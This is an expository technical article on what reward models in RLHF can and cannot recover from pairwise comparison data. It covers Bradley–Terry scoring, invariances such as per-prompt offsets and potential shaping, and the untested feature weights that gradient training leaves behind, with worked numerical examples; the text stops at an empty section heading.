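# Identifiability of preference and reward models from limited comparison data

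## What is a reward model, and what would it mean to identify one?

A reward model is a function that gives an option a numerical score. Engineers fit it to comparisons, each of which records which of two options, usually answers to the same prompt, a rater preferred. Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

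Identifying a reward model means determining, from comparisons alone, the scoring function that produced them. Whether this is possible depends on which pairs the raters saw and how much of the function we need to recover.

### Where the comparisons come from

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor marked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not be compared. The researchers left pairs that could not be compared out of the database. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

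For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt. The reward-model dataset covered 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so anyone fitting a function to such data has to allow for a lot of noise.

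Language models now supply many of the preference judgements, though Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest systems is unknown. In mathematics, a program can build a comparison automatically by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. Some interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers often keep only which answer was preferred before training. Lambert also warns that the label "chosen" means only that an answer was preferred to the alternative shown, and both may have been wrong.

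Once trained, the reward model stands in for the raters. A developer can have a language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a policy (a rule for choosing actions, here the language model itself) to earn more reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the reward model is fitted to predict comparisons but then used to train an agent, and that this mismatch may make the resulting policy suboptimal.

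### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and dividing through gives the form that reward modelling uses:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

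The logistic function σ turns a score difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 into 0.73 and a difference of 3 into 0.95. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. The InstructGPT developers therefore chose a constant that made the average score of the contractors' own example answers zero.

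Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which a person's choices would follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Each answer has a fixed true utility, which each annotator perceives with a personal bias, and the annotator picks whichever answer looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a Gaussian distribution, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model. The noise here is disagreement between annotators, although Sun and colleagues note that other sources of randomness can lead to the same formula.

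Christiano and colleagues adjusted the curve by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other.

### Scores built from features

The original Bradley–Terry model gives each option its own score. This works when there are few options and each is compared many times. Sun and colleagues cite the public chatbot arena, where users vote between answers from competing language models. It had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. But a typical dataset of N individual answers has only N/2 comparisons, with each answer appearing once, and estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons. The separate scores also wouldn't help to score new answers.

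The remedy is to compute the score from features, properties that many answers share. The simplest version is linear:

r(y) = θ · φ(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y)

Here φ(y) lists the d features of answer y (strictly, of the answer together with its prompt) and θ lists their weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) build their theory on this form in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. The standard reward model also ends by multiplying features by weights. It is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which maps the network's internal representation of an answer to one number. But its features have no names, and training usually changes them along with the weights, whereas Zhu and colleagues hold them fixed.

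A small example makes the pieces concrete. Suppose answers have three yes-or-no features: whether the answer is correct, whether it is brief, and whether it discloses private data. The true weights are 2, 0.5 and −3. No answer in the dataset discloses anything, which leaves four kinds of answer:

| Answer | Correct | Brief | Discloses private data | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
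| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong and brief | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a rater compares a correct, long answer with a wrong, brief one, the first answer's features minus the second's give the difference vector (1, −1, 0), usually written Δ. Its dot product with the weights is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so a rater with these weights picks the correct answer about 82% of the time.

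In general, the probability of preferring one answer to another is σ(θ · Δ), which depends on the two feature lists only through their difference, Δ.

Training works backwards from the choices to the weights. For each comparison i, let Δᵢ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that maximise the log-likelihood:

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ log σ(θ · Δᵢ)

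Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. Under the true weights of the example, a rater who picks the correct, long answer contributes log 0.82, about −0.2, and one who picks the wrong, brief answer contributes log 0.18, about −1.7. The sum is largest at the weights that make the whole record of choices most probable. Software usually minimises the same sum with its sign reversed. This is ordinary logistic regression on difference vectors, which Sun and colleagues trace to work by Springall in 1973. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training in the same terms.

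### Unlimited data, growing data and the data at hand

"Can we learn the true weights from comparisons?" combines three questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited comparisons from a given source would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if they would only narrow it down to a set of equivalent functions. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) define identifiability as recovery of the reward function from infinite, exhaustive preferences. They stress that it is a property of the model of how preferences arise, regardless of the algorithm used to fit the reward function.

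The word "exhaustive" in that definition needs qualifying. Any real source has a comparison distribution, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define as how often each pair of answers comes up together, regardless of which one wins. A source can run indefinitely and still show its raters the same few kinds of pair. Identifiability is therefore always relative to a source, and there are reward functions that no amount of data from a given source can separate.

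A method is consistent if its result approaches the truth as the data grow. A method that uses only the first thousand comparisons is inconsistent, even if the full data would determine the answer. No method can be consistent for a quantity that its data source leaves undetermined. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences, and the class of score functions includes one that matches them, then the function that maximises the likelihood in expectation reproduces the true preference probability for almost every pair in the comparison distribution, though the guarantee covers only those pairs.

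Finite-sample error is the error in an estimate that comes from having limited data. For the pair with the true score difference of 1.5, an estimate from 100 judgements will usually land within about 0.5 of the truth, and an estimate from 10,000 within about 0.05, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements. Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound for the linear model that scales similarly, roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Their measure counts errors more heavily in the directions where the dataset's difference vectors vary more, so it describes accuracy on pairs like those in the dataset.

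Developers will also use the model on pairs outside the comparison data. Coverage is the extent to which the compared pairs contain the differences found in those other pairs, and it is distinct from the number of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues fitted linear reward models to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on comparisons from one of the datasets, a general-purpose collection called UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly. The models trained on two safety-focused datasets ordered 74% and 75% correctly, and the model trained on the remaining dataset, SHP, ordered 78% correctly. The safety datasets also scored lowest on connectivity, the researchers' measure of coverage. But coverage does not fully explain the ranking, because SHP had the highest connectivity and still came second. Pukdee and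 colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead to the larger score differences between its answers.

### Scores, ordering or behaviour

We have not yet said what a method should recover. The strictest target is the exact scores, up to an additive constant that does not affect the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. A looser target is the ordering of the options from best to worst. In many settings, an even looser target is the best behaviour according to the scores.

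The example shows that a model can get some of these right and others wrong. Doubling the first two weights, to 4 and 1, keeps the four answers in the table in the same order, but raises the score difference from 1.5 to 3 and the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.95. The scores are then wrong even though the ordering is right. Setting the two weights to 2 and 2.5 instead puts the wrong, brief answer above the correct, long one, so the ordering is wrong too. A system choosing among all four answers would still give the correct, brief one, as it would under the true weights, and would choose wrongly only if that answer were unavailable.

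Sun and colleagues argue that the ordering is enough, because a reward model's purpose is to find the good response, and any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the same response ranked first. This is right for picking the best of several finished answers, but less convincing for reinforcement learning as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes it. The training objective there subtracts a penalty when the language model drifts from its starting point. Doubling every score halves the relative force of that penalty, so the size of the scores affects what the language model ends up doing.

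Knox and colleagues count a reward function as recovered if it has the same set of optimal policies as the true one, even if the reward values differ. Zhu and colleagues judge a reward model by how much true reward a policy loses by taking the action the model scores highest. They show that this loss can stay large even when the weights look well estimated. For any number of comparisons, there is a problem with only four actions where the policy from maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 in expected reward. By contrast, the loss of a cautious variant, which lowers the scores of actions that rarely appear in the dataset, shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

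## What can no number of comparisons reveal?

Even if raters compared every possible pair of options enough times to make random error negligible, many different reward functions could still fit the data perfectly. Which ones fit depends on what kinds of options we let raters compare and how we assume they choose.

### A free constant for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry model leaves one constant free, but when raters only compare answers to the same prompt, it leaves a separate constant free for each prompt.

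Say a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 3 and 1, and two answers to a legal question 2 and 0. It predicts that raters will pick the better answer 88% of the time for both questions. Adding 10 to both legal scores doesn't change those predictions, but now even the worse legal answer scores far higher than the better cooking answer.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot distinguish two reward functions that differ only by a term f(x) that depends on the prompt x. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives a proof, which also covers rankings of more than two answers. The factor e^f(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of every preference probability, so it cancels. The two functions also have the same optimal policy when training gives a bonus for varied answers, because a policy chooses only among answers to a given prompt and f(x)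 changes all their rewards equally. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Even when the trained model is optimal, its implicit reward matches the true one only up to an offset for each prompt.

The constant causes errors when someone compares scores across prompts. A developer might discard every answer that scores below 1, or look for the lowest-scoring prompts to find a language model's weaknesses. In both cases, the scores partly reflect an arbitrary number. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that RLHF can produce useful policies without providing a measure of welfare.

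In practice one network scores all prompts, so it will end up with some constants, but the comparisons don't determine which. Comparisons between answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues analyse, would help determine them. In the example, the better cooking answer should beat the better legal answer 73% of the time under the original scores and almost never under the shifted ones.

### Sorting reward functions into groups

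In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general way to describe what a data source cannot reveal about a reward function. They treat the source as a function f that maps a reward function R to all the data R would generate in the limit, such as the exact preference probability for every pair. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f gives the same output for both, and these groups form the source's invariance partition. Unlimited data can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but cannot distinguish that function from the others in the group.

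The intended use is a function too. Call it g, and let its output be whatever we want from the reward function, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if all members of a group lead to the same result:

f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt. Picking the best answer to a prompt gives the same result with any of these functions, but filtering answers by a fixed threshold does not.

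Anything we compute from the data keeps the data's ambiguity, so no algorithm can split a group without further assumptions, but adding a different kind of data can. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either has alone if neither is at least as informative as the other.

### Potential shaping and masking

The framework matters most for tasks with several steps, such as controlling a robot. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and each transition from a state s to a state s′ earns a reward. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at each later step multiplied by another factor of γ, a discount rate between 0 and 1.

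Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, moves reward between steps. We assign each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for states where the task ends. Then we change the reward of every transition:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, a delivery robot can go from a depot to a customer through a hall or a yard, with γ equal to 0.9. The hall has a potential of 10, and every other state has a potential of 0.

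| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Hall to customer | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Depot to yard | 2 | 2 |
| Yard to customer | 5 | 5 |

The route through the hall returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 before shaping and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 after it. The robot earns its reward on entering the hall instead of on reaching the customer. The yard route returns 6.5 in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry rater who watches complete trips will prefer the hall 92% of the time under both reward functions.

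Comparing clips of only the first step would distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones. The original rewards for that step are 0 for the hall and 2 for the yard, so the rater picks the hall 12% of the time. Under the shaped rewards of 9 and 2, the rater picks the hall 99.9% of the time.

In general, shaping lowers the return of a complete trajectory by the potential of its starting state, because the potentials in between cancel. If all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison of complete trajectories changes. The constant for each prompt is such a shift, because a prompt is a starting state. If raters never compare trajectories with different starting states, each starting state can have its own potential without changing any comparison.

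Masking is cruder because it lets the reward take any value on a chosen set of transitions. If a wall separates the yard from the hall, no clip can show the robot passing through the wall, so a reward of 1,000 for doing so fits the data as well as a reward of −1,000. Such a transition is unreachable, meaning that it never occurs on any trajectory from a permitted start, even if it would be physically possible from some other state. The reward is equally unconstrained on transitions that raters could have seen but never did.

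### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains undetermined for several kinds of comparison. They model a noisy rater with a Boltzmann distribution. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to returns, with the difference in returns multiplied by a number β. A larger β means a more reliable rater. Their noiseless rater always picks the option with the higher return.

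| What raters compare | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| All possible fragments of trajectories, with Boltzmann noise | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Complete trajectories from starting states, with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping with equal starting potentials; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| All possible fragments, without noise | At least the scale of the rewards and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments much more |
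| Complete trajectories, without noise | At least the scale, shaping with equal starting potentials, and rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Gambles over complete trajectories, without noise | The scale, shaping with equal starting potentials, and rewards of unreachable transitions |

Fragments are so informative because they can have any length. A rater could compare a single step with an empty clip, whose return is zero, and the preference probability would give that step's reward directly. If fragment comparisons are noiseless, then in the worst-case environment any change to the reward fits the data as long as it preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero. For noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories, Skalse and colleagues prove that some features of the reward are undetermined, but there may be others.

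A rater who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, because a Boltzmann rater errs more often when the options are close. The error rate therefore measures the difference between them. A noiseless rater gives the same answer whether that difference is 0.1 or 100.

Suppose three options have utilities of either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. Noiseless comparisons between the options give the same ranking in both cases. But a fifty-fifty gamble between the worst and best options is worth 1.5, so it is better than the middle option in the first case and worse in the second. Choices by a Boltzmann rater with β = 1 would distinguish the cases without a gamble, because the rater would pick the best option over the middle one 88% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

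Asking a noiseless rater about gambles recovers the same spacing. If we vary the odds until the rater is indifferent between the gamble and the middle option, the probability of the best outcome is one third when the middle option is worth 1 and two thirds when it is worth 2. This construction, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, explains why gambles leave only the scale and zero point of the returns undetermined.

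The benefit of noise depends heavily on its form. If a rater picked the worse option exactly 10% of the time, however far apart the two options were, we could learn only the order of the options from the rater's choices. Skalse and colleagues also assume that β is known. If it isn't, we again can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling β and halving every reward produces the same probabilities.

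### Harmless in one environment, less so in another

Most of this ambiguity doesn't matter if we want an optimal policy for the environment in which we collected the data. Potential shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays best. Rescaling doesn't change which action is best either, and the agent never encounters impossible or unreachable transitions. Skalse and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann comparisons, of either fragments or complete trajectories, are enough for this purpose.

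Noiseless comparisons are the exception because they don't reveal how much better one outcome is than another. As the gamble shows, choosing well requires that information when actions have uncertain outcomes. Skalse and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning may not find an optimal policy in practice, so it could be prudent to set the stronger requirement of ordering all policies correctly.

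The reassurance weakens when the environment changes. Suppose an agent tries to cross a river, and in training it reaches the far bank half the time and falls in otherwise. An expert's choices depend on the average reward of attempting the crossing. If that average is 1, the expert's behaviour fits rewards of 4 for the bank and −2 for the water, but it also fits 0 for the bank and 2 for the water. In a rougher river, where the agent falls in 90% of the time, the average becomes −1.4 under the first reward function and 1.8 under the second. If staying put earns 0, the agent should stay put under the first and attempt the crossing under the second.

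Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an action's outcome probabilities differ, even slightly, between training and deployment. Then for any number we choose, some reward function with the same average rewards in training gives the action that average reward in deployment. The theorem applies to any data that could be computed from the long-run values of actions, including demonstrations by the usual kinds of idealised expert. It requires rewards that depend on where the agent ends up. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, the action's average reward is the same in training and deployment.

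This problem affects comparisons of trajectories less than Skalse and colleagues' broad warning about transfer might suggest. A rater who watches the clips sees whether the agent reached the bank or fell in the water, so Boltzmann comparisons of fragments determine the reward for each outcome. The comparisons don't determine the reward for transitions that were impossible in training. If someone later adds a door between the yard and the hall, the learned reward for using it could be anything.

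Data from several environments would narrow down the possible reward functions, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers the related problem of inferring preferences from behaviour, also proposes experiments that show how people's choices change between environments, though it calls such experiments a luxury.

### If raters judge decisions instead of outcomes

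All these results assume that raters add up the rewards in a clip. Knox and colleagues think people often judge something else. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the first car hasn't crashed yet. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip.

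Knox and colleagues propose that raters tend to prefer the clip with less regret. The regret of a step is the expected return from acting optimally in that state minus the expected return from taking the chosen action and acting optimally afterwards. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, which is zero if every action is optimal and positive otherwise.

Comparing clips by regret is enough to identify the set of optimal policies, even if the rater is noiseless, because the top-ranked clips are exactly the optimal ones and show which actions are optimal in each state. For example, a safe action might give a reward of 0, while a risky one wins or loses with equal probability and losing gives −10. The risky action is optimal if winning gives 11, but the safe action is optimal if winning gives 9. A noiseless rater who judges by summed reward ranks the win first, the safe result second and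 the loss last in both cases. A noiseless rater who judges by regret prefers both risky clips, even the losing one, to the safe clip when winning gives 11, and prefers the safe clip to both when winning gives 9.

Summed reward has another weakness, which remains even when the comparisons are noisy. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches the exit. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes each step worth +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the exit forever. If the two clips in every pair have the same length, the addition changes both sums equally and no preference changes. Skalse and colleagues' stronger result for fragments avoids this problem because it allows clips of different lengths, while Knox and colleagues assume equal lengths. The two results are therefore consistent, but a developer who shows raters only clips of equal length gets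 the weaker guarantee. When clips last one step, as Knox and colleagues say they do in the best-known language-model applications, the comparisons also contain no information about the discount rate.

Knox and colleagues tested whether people judge by regret, using online workers' preferences about a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted those preferences better and led to policies that people's preferences favoured. But the model assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful for non-experts, and that they credit a good decision even when it turns out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their instructions and the interface.

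### Close options and overlooked differences

A preference near fifty-fifty might mean that two answers are about equally good. It might also mean that one is much better and the raters didn't notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the two situations "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and models both with one equation:

log-odds of choosing an option = η + β × (true score gap)

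The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing the option to the probability of not choosing it. In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the score gap. Here β is how much attention raters give to the difference, and it can vary between comparisons. η is a default tendency, such as a liking for whichever answer comes first.

Suppose raters prefer an answer 62% of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.5. With no default tendency, the gap could be 0.5 with an attention of 1, or 5 with an attention of 0.1. More votes would only make our estimate of the product of gap and attention more precise. Xing expresses this with the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the data constrain each combination of parameters. For one comparison, the matrix has rank at most one, so the votes constrain at most one combination of gap, attention and default.

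Considering many pairs together doesn't solve the problem. Xing proves that if attention and defaults can vary freely between pairs, any set of scores fits the data, because we can choose a default for each pair that makes up the difference between what the scores predict and what we observe. If we rule out defaults, any scores that agree with the majority on each pair will fit. Attention that was the same for every pair would be harmless, since it would only rescale the scores, so the practical importance of the result depends on how much attention varies.

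Uneven attention can even produce the wrong ranking. Let A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all three percentages, because B's large lead over C conflicts with A's small lead over both. The fitted scores put B first.

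Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from the public chatbot arena. Across 15,001 decisive votes on 32 language models, the inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, with frequently compared pairs weighted more heavily. In simulations where a single set of scores was correct, it averaged 2.5% and rarely reached the observed value (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and attention isn't the only possible cause, since pooling votes across many prompts and people could produce the same pattern. The evidence also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side.

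More direct evidence that raters differ comes from an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same true gap moved some participants' log-odds six times as much as others'. Response times, which averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps, added information that the choices lacked. A comparison platform could easily record response times. But judging angles is very different from judging legal advice, and a slow response could still mean either that the pair was close or that the difference was hard to spot.

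### Asking raters for more than a preference

If the choices alone are insufficient, we could give raters another possible answer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets them call two trajectories incomparable, for instance when one car is faster and the other is safer. In the paper's model, each trajectory has a separate score for each objective, and the probability of each response depends on the sum of the differences between the two trajectories' scores and on how widely those differences vary across objectives.

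With a sufficiently rich set of pairs, unlimited responses identify the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also identify the separate scores, but not which objective is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the responses. For example, a trajectory that is better by 2 on one objective and worse by 1 on each of two others produces the same response probabilities as one that is worse by 2 on the first and better by 1 on each of the others. This ambiguity does not affect a policy that maximises the sum, but anyone who wants to give one objective more weight may weight the wrong thing.

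Another approach is to ask about one answer at a time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that give each answer a mean score and a standard deviation, which represents disagreement among raters. For two answers with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the probability of preferring one to the other depends on the difference in means divided by √(s₁² + s₂²). Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 therefore predict the same 76% preference as means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Predictions stay the same when all means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number, or when a constant is added to all the means.

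Fang and colleagues prove that two anchor questions remove both freedoms. Raters say whether an answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2, and 84% of raters say an answer clears the low bar while 16% say it clears the high one. In a normal distribution, these percentages put the low bar one standard deviation below the mean and the high bar one above it. The bars are 2 apart, so the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 1. If the figures for another answer are 69% and 31%, the bars are half a standard deviation either side of its mean, so its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2.

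Because every answer is judged against the same bars, anchor questions can also determine the free constant for each prompt, if raters apply the bars to cooking questions the same way they do to legal ones. Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better downstream policies on four datasets where raters disagree. However, they generated the anchor labels automatically, from the scores of existing reward models or the judgements of language models. If an existing reward model learned only from within-prompt comparisons, its scores also include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and those constants carry over into the anchor labels.

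## Why do learned models contain features the comparisons never tested?

A fitted reward model has a weight for every feature, even when the comparisons leave that weight undetermined. In the three-feature example, no answer in the dataset discloses private data, but the reward model still has a weight for disclosure. That weight affects the score when a language model writes an answer that discloses private data.

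### Flat directions in the likelihood

Each comparison enters the log-likelihood through a single number, the dot product of the weights θ with the difference vector Δᵢ. Suppose a vector v is at right angles to every difference vector in the dataset, so that v · Δᵢ = 0 for all of them. Adding any multiple c of v to the weights then changes none of those numbers:

(θ + cv) · Δᵢ = θ · Δᵢ + c(v · Δᵢ) = θ · Δᵢ

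Moving the weights in the direction of v changes none of the predicted probabilities, so the likelihood stays the same too. Adding any multiple of v to a best-fitting set of weights therefore gives another set that fits equally well.

The four answers in the example give six pairs, with difference vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), some of them repeated. All have a zero in third place, so the flat direction is (0, 0, 1), which changes only the disclosure weight. A new pair might consist of a correct answer that discloses private data and a wrong one that doesn't, neither of them brief. Its difference vector is (1, 0, 1), so the score difference is 2 plus the disclosure weight.

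| Weight on disclosure | Old pair: correct and long preferred to wrong and brief | New pair: correct but disclosing preferred to wrong and not disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (the true weight) | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| +3 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The Fisher information matrix gives the same result. In the linear model, a comparison with difference vector Δ and predicted probability p adds p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ to the matrix. If a feature is zero in every difference vector, its row and column in the matrix are all zeros, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change them.

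The data determine the prediction for a new pair if and only if its difference vector can be built by adding up multiples of the difference vectors in the dataset. For example, (1, 0, 1) can't be built from vectors that all end in zero, so the data don't determine the prediction for that pair. The data determine a single feature's weight if the vector with a 1 for that feature and zeros elsewhere can be built in the same way, and not otherwise.

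### How a feature goes untested

Disclosure is an easy gap to spot because it never occurs in the dataset. But a feature can be common in the dataset and still never differ within a pair. Suppose half the prompts are medical questions and half are cooking questions, and every medical answer ends with advice to see a doctor while no cooking answer does. Half the answers contain the advice, but both answers in a medical pair contain it, so the subtraction removes it. To find this kind of gap, a developer has to count the pairs in which a feature differs, because counting the answers that contain it would miss the problem.

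Pairing a medical answer with a cooking answer would make the advice differ. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. They favour pairs from different prompts because, under their assumptions, the score gaps are larger on average, so raters make fewer mistakes. But when medical answers are paired with cooking answers, the advice would always come with a medical topic, so a preference for the medical answer could be due to either the advice or the topic.

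That is the trouble with features that always move together. Say that whenever one answer in a pair cites sources and the other doesn't, the one with sources is also longer, and that the two answers otherwise match on both features. If we code each feature as 0 or 1, the difference vectors for sources and length are all (1, 1), (−1, −1) or (0, 0), so the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. If raters care about sources and nothing else, the true weights might be 1.5 and 0. Here are some weights that fit equally well, with their predictions for a padded answer against a short one when neither cites anything:

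| Weight on sources | Weight on length | Padded answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (true) | 0 (true) | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 5 | −3.5 | 3% |

Comparisons can also fail to constrain a combination of more than two weights, for example when the change in one feature always equals the sum of the changes in two others. In principle, a few pairs that break this pattern are enough to determine the weights, but estimating them well may take many comparisons.

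Comparisons can also test a feature over only part of its range. Suppose raters saw only answers of 100 to 300 words, and each extra 100 words in that range added 1 to the score. A linear model fitted to these comparisons has one weight for length. The data determine this weight, so there is no flat direction, and with enough data its standard error is tiny. The model then predicts that raters would prefer a 1,000-word answer to a 300-word one 99.9% of the time. If the true score falls by 1 for every 100 words past 300, they would prefer the longer answer only 0.1% of the time.

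We can see the gap only if we describe length with two features, one counting words up to 300 and the other counting words beyond 300. The second feature is zero in every answer, so the comparisons don't constrain its weight, just as they don't constrain the weight on disclosure. The gap isn't visible in the one-weight model because that model assumes the two weights are equal. I think this is the hardest of the three cases to catch, because every check on the fitted model's own features finds no problem.

 

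### What sets the weight instead

Fitting software returns one point on the ridge, and the algorithm and its settings decide which. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest. With step size η, a step is:

θ_new = θ + η Σᵢ (1 − σ(θ · Δᵢ)) Δᵢ

Each comparison moves the weights along its own difference vector, and moves them further when the model gave the rater's choice a low probability. Training therefore only adds multiples of the difference vectors to the weights, so any component of the weights orthogonal to all of those vectors keeps its starting value, however long training lasts.

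Suppose a model's weights on correctness, brevity and disclosure of private data start at (0, 0, 0.4), with the 0.4 chosen at random. In the first comparison, a rater prefers a correct, long answer to a wrong, brief one. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.5, so a step of size 1 changes the weights to (0.5, −0.5, 0.4). With enough comparisons, the first two weights approach 2 and 0.5, but the third stays at 0.4 because no comparison tests it. The trained model therefore adds 0.4 to the score of every answer that discloses private data, although no rater's choice contributed to that bonus.

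When features move together, the learned weights also depend on the units. Suppose the developer measures length so that it changes by 2 whenever sources change by 1. The weights now fit the comparisons if the weight on sources plus twice the weight on length is 1.5. Gradient descent from zero raises the length weight twice as fast as the sources weight and stops at 0.3 for sources and 0.6 for length, so length accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5. Adam, a popular variant, evens out the steps by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. It stops at about 0.5 for each, so length accounts for 1.0. The two models fit the comparisons equally well, but on the padded answer without sources they predict 77% and 73%, when the truth is 50%.

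Adam wouldn't move the disclosure weight, because its gradient is always zero, but the example shows that Adam can move weights along a flat direction that mixes several features. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026), a single-author preprint on the geometry of neural networks, reports a related difficulty in which predictions about how training approaches unconstrained directions hold for a suitable form of gradient descent but not for standard Adam.

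Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The comparisons counteract this shrinkage only for the weights they test, so at 0.1% per step an untested disclosure weight of 0.4 falls to 0.15 after 1,000 steps and 0.003 after 5,000. This removes the effect of the starting value, but a weight of zero still means that raters don't care about disclosure. With that weight, the model predicts that the disclosing answer has an 88% chance of winning, when the true figure is 27%.

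Deleting the feature has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. Statisticians often recommend simplifying a model this way when the data can't determine a parameter. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, questions whether this is always wise, since the simpler model may rest on dubious assumptions. He considers keeping the larger model and adding even crude prior information about the parameter.

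### What a prior can and cannot add

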